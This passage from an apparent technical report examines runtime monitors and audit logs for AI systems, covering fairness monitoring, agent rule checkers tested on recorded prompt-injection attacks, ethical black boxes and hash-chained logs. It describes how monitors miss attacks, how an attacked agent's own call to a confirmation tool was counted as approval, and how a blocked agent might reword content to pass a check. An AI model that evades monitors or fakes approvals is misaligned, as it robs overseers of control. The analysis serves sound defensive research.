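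Suppose the bank has approved 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, and that its decisions are independent of one another. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, after n decisions in a group, the observed approval rate differs from the true probability by at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), except with probability at most δ. To be 95% confident about both rates together, the bank can set δ to 0.025 for each. The error in the gap is at most the sum of the errors in the two rates.

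| Decisions in each group | Error in each rate | Error in the gap | Interval for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 9.4 points | 18.7 points | −8.7 to 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 9.4 points | 0.6 to 19.4 |
| 4,000 | 2.3 points | 4.7 points | 5.3 to 14.7 |

After 250 decisions per group, the bank cannot rule out that its true policy favours group B. After 1,000, it can only just rule out equal rates, and it cannot say that the gap exceeds five points. Establishing that takes about 4,000 decisions per group if the observed gap stays at ten points. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the bank has to wait for 80,000 applications.

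This calculation is cautious. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* that a sharper bound is available when the two groups are independent. With δ at 0.05, applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the gap itself reduces the error to about 12 points after 250 decisions per group and 6 after 1,000. A bank and its critics could therefore draw different conclusions from the same trace by using different methods, so the specification should name the statistical method as well as the limit.

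A regulator needs the interval only to infer the bank's policy from its decisions, for example to judge whether a difference in approval rates between groups reflects how the bank decides or could be chance. The share of each group that the bank approved last year can be counted exactly, so it needs no interval.

### A monitor that people consult after every decision

The 95% in the table applies to a single check of the data, at a time the bank fixed in advance. A run-time monitor updates its interval after every decision, and each update gives the interval another chance to miss the true value. Henzinger and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that, for a fair coin, an interval of this kind is certain to miss at some point if the tosses go on forever. Even a bank that treated both groups identically would eventually set off the alarm. A bank could also exploit this by checking every day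 and publishing the result from the day the gap looked smallest.

The remedy is an interval that is valid at all times, which means that with 95% probability it contains the true value after every decision, past and future. Statisticians construct one by dividing the run into increasingly long stretches and splitting the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give the margin of error for a single rate as √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln n / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / n).

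With this formula, the error in the gap is about 38 points after 250 decisions per group and 20 points after 1,000, roughly twice as large as before. The observed gap of ten points is no longer enough to rule out equal rates after 1,000 decisions per group. That now takes about 4,000, whereas a single check planned in advance takes about 900.

A regulator who does not need continuous monitoring can get a narrower interval. If she schedules sixteen quarterly audits in advance and divides the 5% equally among them, the error at an audit with 1,000 decisions per group is about 12 points. The wider interval of continuous monitoring is justified when somebody would act on an alarm immediately, for example by suspending the model.

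### Hidden states and changing models

When Henzinger and colleagues tested the simpler kind of monitor in their 2025 paper, its intervals were centred on the true values. Each update took 13 to 54 millionths of a second. The tests simulated lending and college admissions as Markov chains, so the monitor's assumptions held by construction. The tests also used intervals that are valid only when checked once.

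A third party would see less than these monitors did. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, observe that it will often see only part of an applicant's record, perhaps her group and the decision but not her credit score. The visible events may then depend on one another in ways the third party cannot see. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone tosses one coin for a long stretch, then switches to the other. In the long run heads and tails are equally common, but a monitor that assumes independent tosses would report a bias with high confidence during the first stretch. A bank that processed one branch's applications for a month and then another's could mislead a monitor in the same way.

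To guard against this, the monitor needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process. It also has to assume that the process has already settled into its long-run pattern. Both assumptions are hard for an outsider to check, and a cautious limit means the monitor needs many more observations. In a simulated lending process with 171 hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues used a limit of about 170,590 steps. After some 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly converged on the true value, but the interval still covered every possible value. They calculate that reducing the error in the approval gap to ten points would take about a trillion observations. At 1,000 applications a day, collecting them would take more than two million years.

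They conclude that tighter bounds on the mixing time and a more direct estimate would help. In a smaller experiment, replacing a cautious mixing time of 205 steps with the true value of 7.45 made the intervals about five times narrower. A regulator could more easily require the bank to disclose the hidden fields, so that the simpler monitor applies.

Retraining breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities. Suppose a bank's old model had no gap between the groups over 1,000 decisions per group, and its new model has a gap of 20 points. After another 250 decisions per group, the gap averaged over the whole run is only four points. The monitor should start again with each new version, but a bank that retrains every month may never collect enough decisions on one version for the monitor to reach a verdict.

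Every statistical method needs some assumption about how the process it monitors can change. Cano and colleagues prove this with a process that produces tails until some unknown moment and heads from then on. While only tails have appeared, a monitor cannot tell whether the switch to heads will ever come, so it cannot estimate the long-run share of heads.

A monitor can track a changing process if the effect of each event is known. The 2023 lending monitor by Henzinger and colleagues tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, so in a group of 1,000 people each event moves the average by a thousandth of a point. The monitor subtracts the accumulated changes from each score it observes, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and adds the changes back to estimate the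 current average.

In their simulations, a bank that maximised its own reward became fairer over time, by this measure, than a bank that enforced equal opportunity. According to the paper, this can happen because a bank that wants equal approval rates among eligible people may lend to more people in the disadvantaged group who then default, which lowers that group's scores. A monitor that checked only the bank's individual decisions would miss this. But the method depends on the rule linking repayments to scores, and real scoring formulas are more complicated and often secret.

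In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a more practical tool that can calculate shares over a sliding window, such as the past day. The user writes an alarm condition, such as two groups' approval rates differing by more than a set amount. Because the alarm responds to observed shares, a few unusual cases can set it off, but the user can reduce this effect by starting from an assumed rate. They ran the tool on decisions that the Google Play Store reported to a European Union database in December 2025. Software made more than 90% of the moderation decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends.

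### Other runs and missing outcomes

A refused applicant in group B may want to know whether the bank would have approved her had she belonged to group A, but the trace contains only the decision the bank made. Her question involves a hyperproperty, which is a requirement that compares two or more runs. Confidentiality is the standard example. Checking whether a system leaks a secret requires comparing runs that differ only in the secret, since each run may look harmless by itself.

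A monitor can sometimes get around this limit by triggering a second run instead of waiting for one. If the model's weights are fixed, the bank can resubmit the application with only the applicant's group changed and compare the two outputs. But the model may not use the group, and may rely on postcode or occupation instead. Somebody then has to decide which of these would have been different if the applicant had belonged to the other group. That depends on causes in the world, which the bank cannot determine by resubmitting the application.

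A monitor can also compare different people within one trace. Henzinger and colleagues describe a check that searches the last ten decisions for two applicants from different groups with the same credit score, one approved and the other refused. The check resembles the mortgage norm about similar customers and has the same weakness, since two people with equal scores may differ in other ways that matter.

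Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. A mortgage runs for decades, and the bank may have replaced its model several times before it knows who repaid. When Baumeister and colleagues applied their tool to data from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, checking the specification meant waiting up to two years after each assessment to learn whether the person had reoffended. The 2023 lending monitor avoids this problem by assuming that repayment or default follows immediately. A bank could use missed payments in the first year instead, but it would then be monitoring a different requirement and should record the substitution.

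Other outcomes never arrive, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Cano and colleagues note that the usual machine-learning setting assumes the truth comes out whatever the bank decides. Without this assumption, a monitor for equal opportunity can learn very little. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 760 | 450 |
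| Refused | 200 | 500 |
| Share of good payers approved, if every refused applicant would have repaid | 79% | 47% |
| Share of good payers approved, if no refused applicant would have repaid | 100% | 100% |

The gap could be anywhere from 53 points in favour of group A to 21 points in favour of group B. A million more applications in the same proportions would leave this range unchanged, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, not from chance. The bank could narrow the range by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If it lent to 50 of the 500 such applicants in group B and 20 repaid, it could estimate that 200 of the 500 were good payers, and that it normally approves about 69% of the good payers in that group. But the other 30 would default and might lose their homes, so a bank can reasonably decline to run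 this experiment with mortgages, though it might run it with small loans. If it declines, it should not promise in its specification that a monitor will check equal opportunity.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A temporal-logic monitor treats the label on each event as correct. This is safe enough for a payment, but the care robot's labels, such as "undressed", come from a trained model that can be wrong. Under a "never" rule, one false label is enough to produce a permanent verdict of "violated", so even a small error rate matters over many images. If the model wrongly reports a forbidden event once in 1,000 images, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false violation over 5,000 images is 99%.

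Trained models are often least reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Designers therefore add an out-of-distribution monitor, which gives each input a score for how familiar it looks. One simple method uses the model's confidence in its most likely answer, and others measure the input's distance from the training examples. The designer picks a threshold, often the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and the system hands any input that scores below it to a person or switches to a safe default.

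In 2017 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested such monitors on a network trained to classify small photographs. In one comparison at the 95% threshold, the simple confidence method wrongly accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while their improved method, ODIN, accepted 4.3%. Such results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. OpenOOD, a 2022 benchmark, separates inputs that closely resemble the training data from those that plainly do not, and detectors do markedly worse on the close ones. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of model on photographs of animals and vehicles to judge how probable an image is. They reported that the models rated unfamiliar pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs of the kind they had learned from.

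Even a monitor with the better figures would give a bank many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are unlike the training data, and the monitor is as accurate on them as ODIN was on images, which is a generous assumption. It flags 96 of the 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 ordinary applications, so about five in six alarms are false. Loan officers who see this many false alarms may start to approve flagged cases without reading them.

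Unfamiliarity is also only a rough sign of error. The tax network discriminated against taxi drivers, who were well represented in its training data, so an out-of-distribution monitor would probably not have flagged them. Such a monitor might flag the freelancers with irregular deposits and healthy balances, but only if it checked the two features together, because each is common by itself. If it did, those freelancers would wait longer for a decision than employees, and the bank would also need a requirement about waiting times.

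### What nobody wrote down

A monitor checks only the requirements in its specification, so it cannot detect that the bank's file omits interest rates. More data and narrower intervals would only strengthen its finding that the bank meets the limit on approvals.

One response is to monitor for any unusual change, whether or not it breaks a requirement. This helps with sudden faults, such as the rise in flagged content after the o4-mini update. It does not help with a harm present from the first day, because the monitor would learn the harmful pattern as normal. A detected change also doesn't show by itself whether anything is wrong. For example, approvals in group B might jump by ten points because the bank introduced a bias or because it corrected one.

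Recording more than is required is a better safeguard, provided that somebody looks at the record. Baumeister and colleagues' specification compared languages and didn't mention days of the week, but they noticed the weekend pattern in German moderation because the tool plotted the daily figures. Fewer German-speaking moderators may work at weekends, though the data cannot confirm this. A regulator could ask Google about the pattern and write a new requirement once she has the answer.

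## How monitors perform on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses, one step at a time, which software tools to use on a task. Its trace consists of the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results. Monitors usually read only this trace, so they can judge what the agent did but not why.

A rule about single steps can miss a harm that arises from a sequence. Nian and colleagues' agent sent an email that disclosed information from a customer's record. If the agent had permission both to read records and to send email, a monitor that checked each call separately would have passed both.

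### Rules about a step and rules about a path

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that an agent must obey while it runs. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other rules stop the agent, substitute a fixed action or make the model reconsider.

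In one test by Wang and colleagues, hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, let 58 run that they judged harmless. In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they then tested, so such rules would probably do worse against risks nobody had described.

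An AgentSpec condition can refer to earlier steps, but the transfer rule applies only to the pending payment. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that organisations should govern the agent's whole execution path. Their policies take four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the step it proposes, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The output is a number from 0 to 1, which they read as the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path, because it either lets an agent send email or does not, regardless of its earlier steps. A prompt instruction is not a policy in this sense, because it makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one.

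One of Kaptein and colleagues' policies scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If that data is at level 3 on a scale that ends at 4, the score is 0.75. If a second policy gives the same message 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8), or 0.8. Nobody has shown that three-quarters of such messages would be violations, so these numbers are less exact than they look. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating the scores is an open problem, and they report no experiments.

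### Five rules replayed over recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules about the path without running any agent. They fed existing traces into MonPoly, a monitor for a form of temporal logic that can also refer to particular data, such as a payee, and to lengths of time. Their five rules require an earlier approval before the agent does any of the following:

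- deletes or cancels something
- switches off a protection
- moves money
- sends data out
- operates a device or changes a setting

The first rule is G (destructive(a) → O approved(a)) for every action a, where O p means that p held at this event or an earlier one. On the recorded runs, the researchers accepted any earlier approval in the same run. The rules therefore have the same weakness as the bank's simpler payment formula, where one approval covers every later payment.

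Before the monitor can apply a rule, software sorts the tool calls into types by looking for certain words in their names. In one recorded chain, an agent searched a database, read from it, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The software ignored the first two calls and counted the third as an approval, so the monitor reported no violation. But this chain was an attack. The agent itself had called the confirmation tool, and the tool's name does not show that any person agreed. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) similarly warns that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval.

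The chain comes from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which each call looks harmless until the last one. The monitor flagged the final, harmful call in 347 of them, or 71.8%. Attacks in the second collection, AgentDojo, hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Of 1,931 such attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o, the monitor flagged 1,354, or 70.1%. It also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs, or 29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 38%. STAC has no benign runs, so the monitor's false-alarm rate on that collection is unknown.

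GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the pattern is not peculiar to it. Across the 22 models with undefended runs in AgentDojo, the monitor flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between 17% and 35% of benign runs. The type of task made a larger difference:

| AgentDojo tasks (GPT-4o) | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
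| Workspace (email and calendar) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Kekatos and colleagues call their general rules "a triage filter, not a gate". In the banking tests, the monitor caught about 97% of successful attacks but also flagged 19 of the 24 benign runs, since ordinary customers, like attackers, want the agent to move money. At these rates, if one banking run in a hundred contained a successful attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 97 real alarms and 7,840 false ones.

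In AgentDojo, the monitor raised its first alarm before the harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in 17.7%, and it raised no alarm in 29.9%. Early alarms typically came one call ahead. In STAC, where the harm is concentrated in the last call, the corresponding figures were 11.8%, 61.5% and 26.7%. Some of AgentDojo's early alarms may have been false alarms that happened to precede the harm, because an attacked agent may also carry out the user's own task and the monitor may have flagged a legitimate email sent before the harmful call.

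Other harms do not show in the sequence of calls. On R-Judge, a third collection, the monitor flagged 23.6% of 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a disclosure of private information, which a monitor cannot detect if it sees only the type of each action.

### Approvals and times missing from the logs

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the logs rather than the logic. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an explicit approval, and only six of the 483 STAC chains do. Where approvals are missing, a rule against unapproved risky actions flags every risky action, and a simple keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. None of the three collections records when each event occurred, so a monitor cannot check, for example, whether a customer's consent is less than 24 hours old.

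AgentDojo has no approvals because its user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a customer-service test whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes a booking or an order. In 52.5% of the 1,980 τ-bench runs examined, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Test designers can therefore record approvals if they let the user answer the agent. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how well the five rules would work with better logs.

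The researchers were able to test one improvement using the existing logs. In two AgentDojo runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. It pays a supplier from the account's history in the first run, and an account number found only in an email in the second. The original rule does not distinguish between these runs, but a narrower rule that flags only payees absent from the account's earlier records can. Compared with the money rule alone, the narrower rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 benign banking runs, while the share of successful attacks it caught fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The narrower rule relies on the recorded history, so that history must be trustworthy.

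Sorting calls by name also caused errors. The first version of the software took the letters "ack" as a sign of acknowledgement, so it counted "invite_user_to_slack" as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting this mistake and a related one raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected software chose the right type for 47 of 54 tool names that the researchers had labelled by hand.

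### From a sentence to a formula

Someone must also translate the organisation's policy into formal rules. Few compliance officers can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models for the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. Its main evidence is a test in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language preserved the original meaning.

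The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well GPT-4o could translate descriptions of simple planning problems into that language. Of its translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For example, a request for a tower of three blocks might become a grammatical, solvable description of a tower of two. The higher figure is for the best model that had received extra training for the task.

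This is weak evidence about safety rules today, because the test problems involved tasks such as stacking blocks and the model is more than two years old. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They judged 450 formulas by hand and concluded that general-purpose models can achieve "practically significant performance" without special training. The sample is small, but these requirements are much closer to what a bank would need to translate.

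Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for household robots. Of the tasks that these rules stopped, 95.56% were dangerous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the dangerous tasks. A missing rule is harder for a user to notice than one that keeps stopping harmless tasks, because it produces no alarm and the monitor's clean record gives false assurance. To make mistakes easier to spot, Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain in plain words which part of the requirement each part of its formula expressed. These explanations can also be wrong, so they do not replace testing the formula on invented traces.

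### Blocked actions and completed tasks

A monitor with a correct rule can block an action, but the agent still has to finish its task some other way. ProbGuard learns from earlier traces how agents come to break a rule and warns when a violation becomes likely. Dantas and colleagues report that in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

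The review gives more weight to a discouraging result from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The same model, in a second role, checked each proposed action against the company's policy and sent violations back for revision. In one setting this check intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the models completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

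Dantas and colleagues conclude from this that enforcement lowers the rate of safe completion, because a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route. The figures do not support that conclusion, because the rate was already very low without enforcement. The models completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely without any check, depending on the model and the company, and between 0% and 4.7% with the policy check. They often invented a customer's details instead of obtaining them, and a single violation that gets through makes the whole task count as unsafe. They were also far smaller than the leading models, which may recover better from a refusal. The study does show that blocking bad actions does not make a weak agent competent. It also shows that agents with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without one.

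*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found a similarly small benefit for agents that operate a computer. Its best guardrail reduced unsafe completions from 17 to 15 of 45 tasks (37.8% to 33.3%) and left safe completions unchanged.

Dantas and colleagues grade the certainty of nine main claims in this field and rate seven of them "very low", which they define as meaning that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the claims about translation and blocking and one about ProbGuard's early warnings. Even these grades may be generous, because the team starts every claim at "high" and marks it down for defects, whereas observational studies start at "low" under the medical guidelines they adapted. A single reviewer also chose the 38 studies, and when the team repeated the search, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had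 missed.

### A verdict after the event

These results are worse for prevention than for accountability. To prevent harm, a monitor must flag an action before it takes effect, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A forum can examine the action afterwards. In most STAC chains, the only alarm came at the harmful call itself, so a blocking system would have had only one chance to act. An auditor who reads the trace the next day would find that alarm as useful as an earlier one.

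An auditor can also correct a rule and reapply it to the same trace, as Kekatos and colleagues did after they found the Slack error. Kaptein and colleagues insist on deterministic policies partly so that a second auditor with the same record will get the same score. They add that checking afterwards is the only option for a company whose supplier provides an agent's logs but no way to intercept its actions.

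A forum needs the verdict to be right, though, because somebody may have to pay damages or lose a job because of it. The five rules fall well short of this on the existing logs. A violation in AgentDojo's banking runs means only that the agent took a risky type of action, such as moving money or changing a setting, and that the log contains no earlier approval. If a bank kept logs like these and an officer approved a payment by telephone, the monitor would report the same violation as if nobody had approved it, and correcting the rule later could not recover the missing approval. For this bank, recording who approved which payment, and when, would do more to establish whether a payment was approved than a better monitor would.

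The bank should also record what its monitor prevented. Ferrando distinguishes attempts from completed effects, so a blocked request belongs in the audit history even though it changes nothing in the world. If the monitor blocked forty attempts by an agent to pay out loans without approval, no customer would have lost anything, but a regulator could still ask why the bank left the agent running after the first few.

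## What a record must contain to settle a dispute

Nobody can add a missing approval to a log afterwards, so someone has to decide what the record will contain before a dispute arises, which means guessing what people will argue about.

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Early recorders stored little more than navigation data and control movements, while modern ones store more than 1,000 quantities. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an equivalent device, so that investigators can discover how and why a robot caused an accident. They call it an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical not to have one.

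### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The box stores the robot's sensor readings, motor commands, actual joint positions and decisions, each with a date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot change the robot's behaviour. The record must also name a responsible person and give contact details.

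However, the draft requires only the robot's clock time and a checksum in the operational data. Sensor readings are optional because robots have different sensors, but the field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is also optional. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a box that stores almost nothing about what the robot did.

When the box is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Flight recorders work the same way and typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data. That suits a crash, which people notice at once. A rejected mortgage applicant may not learn for months that similar people got loans, and by then a bank that overwrote its log would have lost the evidence.

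Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine how investigators would use such a box. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to call for help. The box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her flat, including around the time she fell. It also shows faulty camera data and several spoken requests for help with the connection, but it has no entry for the fall itself. The box can establish when the robot's senses failed, but the investigators have to interview people to find out why. The likely reason for the faulty camera data comes from the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week.

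Sometimes a record could have settled a dispute if it had included one more quantity. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) describes a cleaning robot left alone with a vase, which its owner later finds broken. The log shows when the robot's bumper touched something, but not what it touched. Touches usually come 30 seconds apart, when the robot crosses the room, or 5 seconds apart, when it turns. A touch after 15 seconds suggests that the robot hit something other than a wall, perhaps the vase, or perhaps a cat that then jumped into the vase. Storing the robot's position every 5 seconds might have been enough to show whether it hit the vase.

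Since nobody can list every relevant event in advance, Kacianka and colleagues want logs that engineers can extend after release, but an extension helps only with later incidents. They also recommend combining the robot's log with outside observation, such as a camera in the room, which may capture events the designers never expected.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) is more ambitious and proposes storing the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. This could work for a robot that reasons from written rules, because each state shows which rule applied, but not for a trained network, which has no such rules.

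Making the decision repeatable is more realistic for a trained model. If the bank stores the application, the exact version of the model and the cut-off, an investigator can run the case again and vary it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run may differ from the first, and the record also has to include the original output.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict that an auditor has to defend. It has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part requires a separate condition, and a log can fail any one of them while meeting the rest. Their agent that disclosed customer data by email could leave a defective log in at least five ways:

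| Condition | The auditor's question | A log that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a blocked first attempt, a retry and a human approval |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It does not mark which data were confidential |
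| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not the person or agent that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator could have edited it after the complaint |

Suppose the log shows only that the agent read a customer's record at 10:02 and sent an email at 10:06. The agent may have sent its first draft without any check. Or a policy check may have blocked the first draft, after which the agent reworded it and an employee approved the result. In the first case, a regulator would want to question whoever decided to run the agent without a check. In the second, she would want to know what the employee saw when approving the email, and whether the rewording removed the confidential data or only got it past the check.

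An entry that reads "approved" can be ambiguous. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes that each record state whether the approval could have stopped the action or whether the system only imported the evidence afterwards. An employee who could not have prevented the action is much less accountable for it.

A log can also have an entry for every relevant action but too little detail to reconstruct them. If the agent took ten relevant actions and each entry has only two of the five details needed, the log covers 100% of the actions and preserves 40% of the detail. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately. They have no settled way to distinguish a stage that never took place from one that nobody recorded, though they suggest that explicit entries for the start and end of each stage may be necessary.

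### How one missing field defeats a rule

Nian and colleagues also prove that, for a rule a machine can check, a log cannot show either compliance or violation if a field needed to decide the rule is missing from every relevant entry. Combining entries yields only the fields that at least one of them contains, so adding more entries without that field does not help.

Suppose the bank forbids officers to approve payments on applications they handled themselves. If its log records approvals without the approver's name, nobody can tell from the log whether an officer broke the rule, however many entries it contains. Adding a field for the approver's name would let the bank check every future payment against the rule.

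The proposition is slightly too strong. If a complete log shows that nobody approved a payment, an auditor can report a breach of the bank's approval rule without knowing any names, but the definition used in the proof would make that case undecidable too. "Undecidable" also differs from a run-time monitor's "undecided", which later events may resolve, because later events cannot add a name to last year's entries. For many of the AgentDojo runs, whose logs did not record approvals, "undecidable" would have been a more accurate verdict than the monitor's "violated".

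A bank can use the proposition before launch by going through its specification and listing what each rule needs:

| Rule | Fields the log needs |
| --- | --- |
| A new approval before every payment | The payment, the approval it used, the approver and both times |
| A person reviews every refusal within ten working days | The time of the refusal, the reviewer and the time of the review |
| The score uses only information that the customer gives the tax agency | Every input to the score and its source |
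| Approval rates in two groups stay within a set distance | The decision, the applicant's group and the version of the model |

The method works only for rules of this kind. It doesn't cover a rule that the agent must not disclose anything that could identify a customer, because whether the agent has broken it depends on what a reader could work out from the email. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

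### Logs that reveal tampering

Suppose that, after the complaint, a company employee deletes the entry about the blocked first email. In an ordinary database, the deletion might go unnoticed. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels: no protection, append-only storage that prevents deletion and reordering, hash-chaining, and digital signatures.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that share one. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is the email case with invented fingerprints of four characters (real ones are much longer):

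| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent reads the customer's record | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Policy check blocks the email | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Employee approves a new version | a94b | 03f2 |
| 4 | Agent sends the email | 03f2 | d85a |

If the employee deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains a94b, which no longer matches any entry. If he rewrites entry 2, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the a94b in entry 3. But he could quickly recompute entries 3 and 4 so that the fingerprints match. Someone else can then detect the change only if they have kept a later fingerprint, such as d85a, to compare with the altered log.

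Digital signatures make it harder for a dishonest employee to alter the log. The logging system signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the private key cannot sign altered entries. The company usually holds that key, however, so signatures offer less protection against a dishonest company. To guard against the company itself, the logging system could send the log's latest fingerprint to a regulator every day. The fingerprint would reveal practically nothing about the entries, but the company could no longer rewrite them unnoticed.

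A chain cannot show that its entries are true or that every event was logged. Signing an old log protects it only against later changes. The draft standard for the ethical black box offers even less protection because its checksum is not cryptographic. The checksum can detect accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters an entry can compute a new checksum to match.

### Evidence from three tools

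Nian and colleagues support their case with results on weaknesses in existing software, the overhead of recording, and what investigators can recover without logs. All of these results come from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

The first tool scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These are security weaknesses, so the total does not measure auditability. They matter for auditability indirectly, because an agent's records are hard to trust if an attacker can make it run arbitrary commands.

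The number is also uncertain, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. A later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings on the agent software OpenClaw, and an automatic check classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the false-positive rate may differ for the six projects.

The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and writes a signed and hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so delay is not a good reason to go without protected records. Aegis also wrongly stopped or held six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), though the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2.6%. Its entries identify the session and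 the program that made a call, but they omit the whole chain of people and agents that led to it, which is a serious gap in a dispute about responsibility.

The third tool estimates which of several agents wrote each part of a text when the logs are missing. While each agent writes, the tool slightly shifts the agent's choice of words according to that agent's secret key. An auditor who has the keys can later move a window along the text, check which key fits best at each position, and look for the points where the best fit changes. With four to six agents, the tool correctly attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words).

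When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the attribution score fell to between 21% and 24%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time, so if the score is a simple share of correct answers, it is no better than chance. Rival methods scored only 0 to 4%, which suggests a stricter measure, but *Auditable Agents* does not define it. Under either measure, the score is far too low to justify blaming anyone. The method also works only if somebody installed it before the agents wrote the text, so it too depends on preparing for a dispute.

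### Duties under the AI Act

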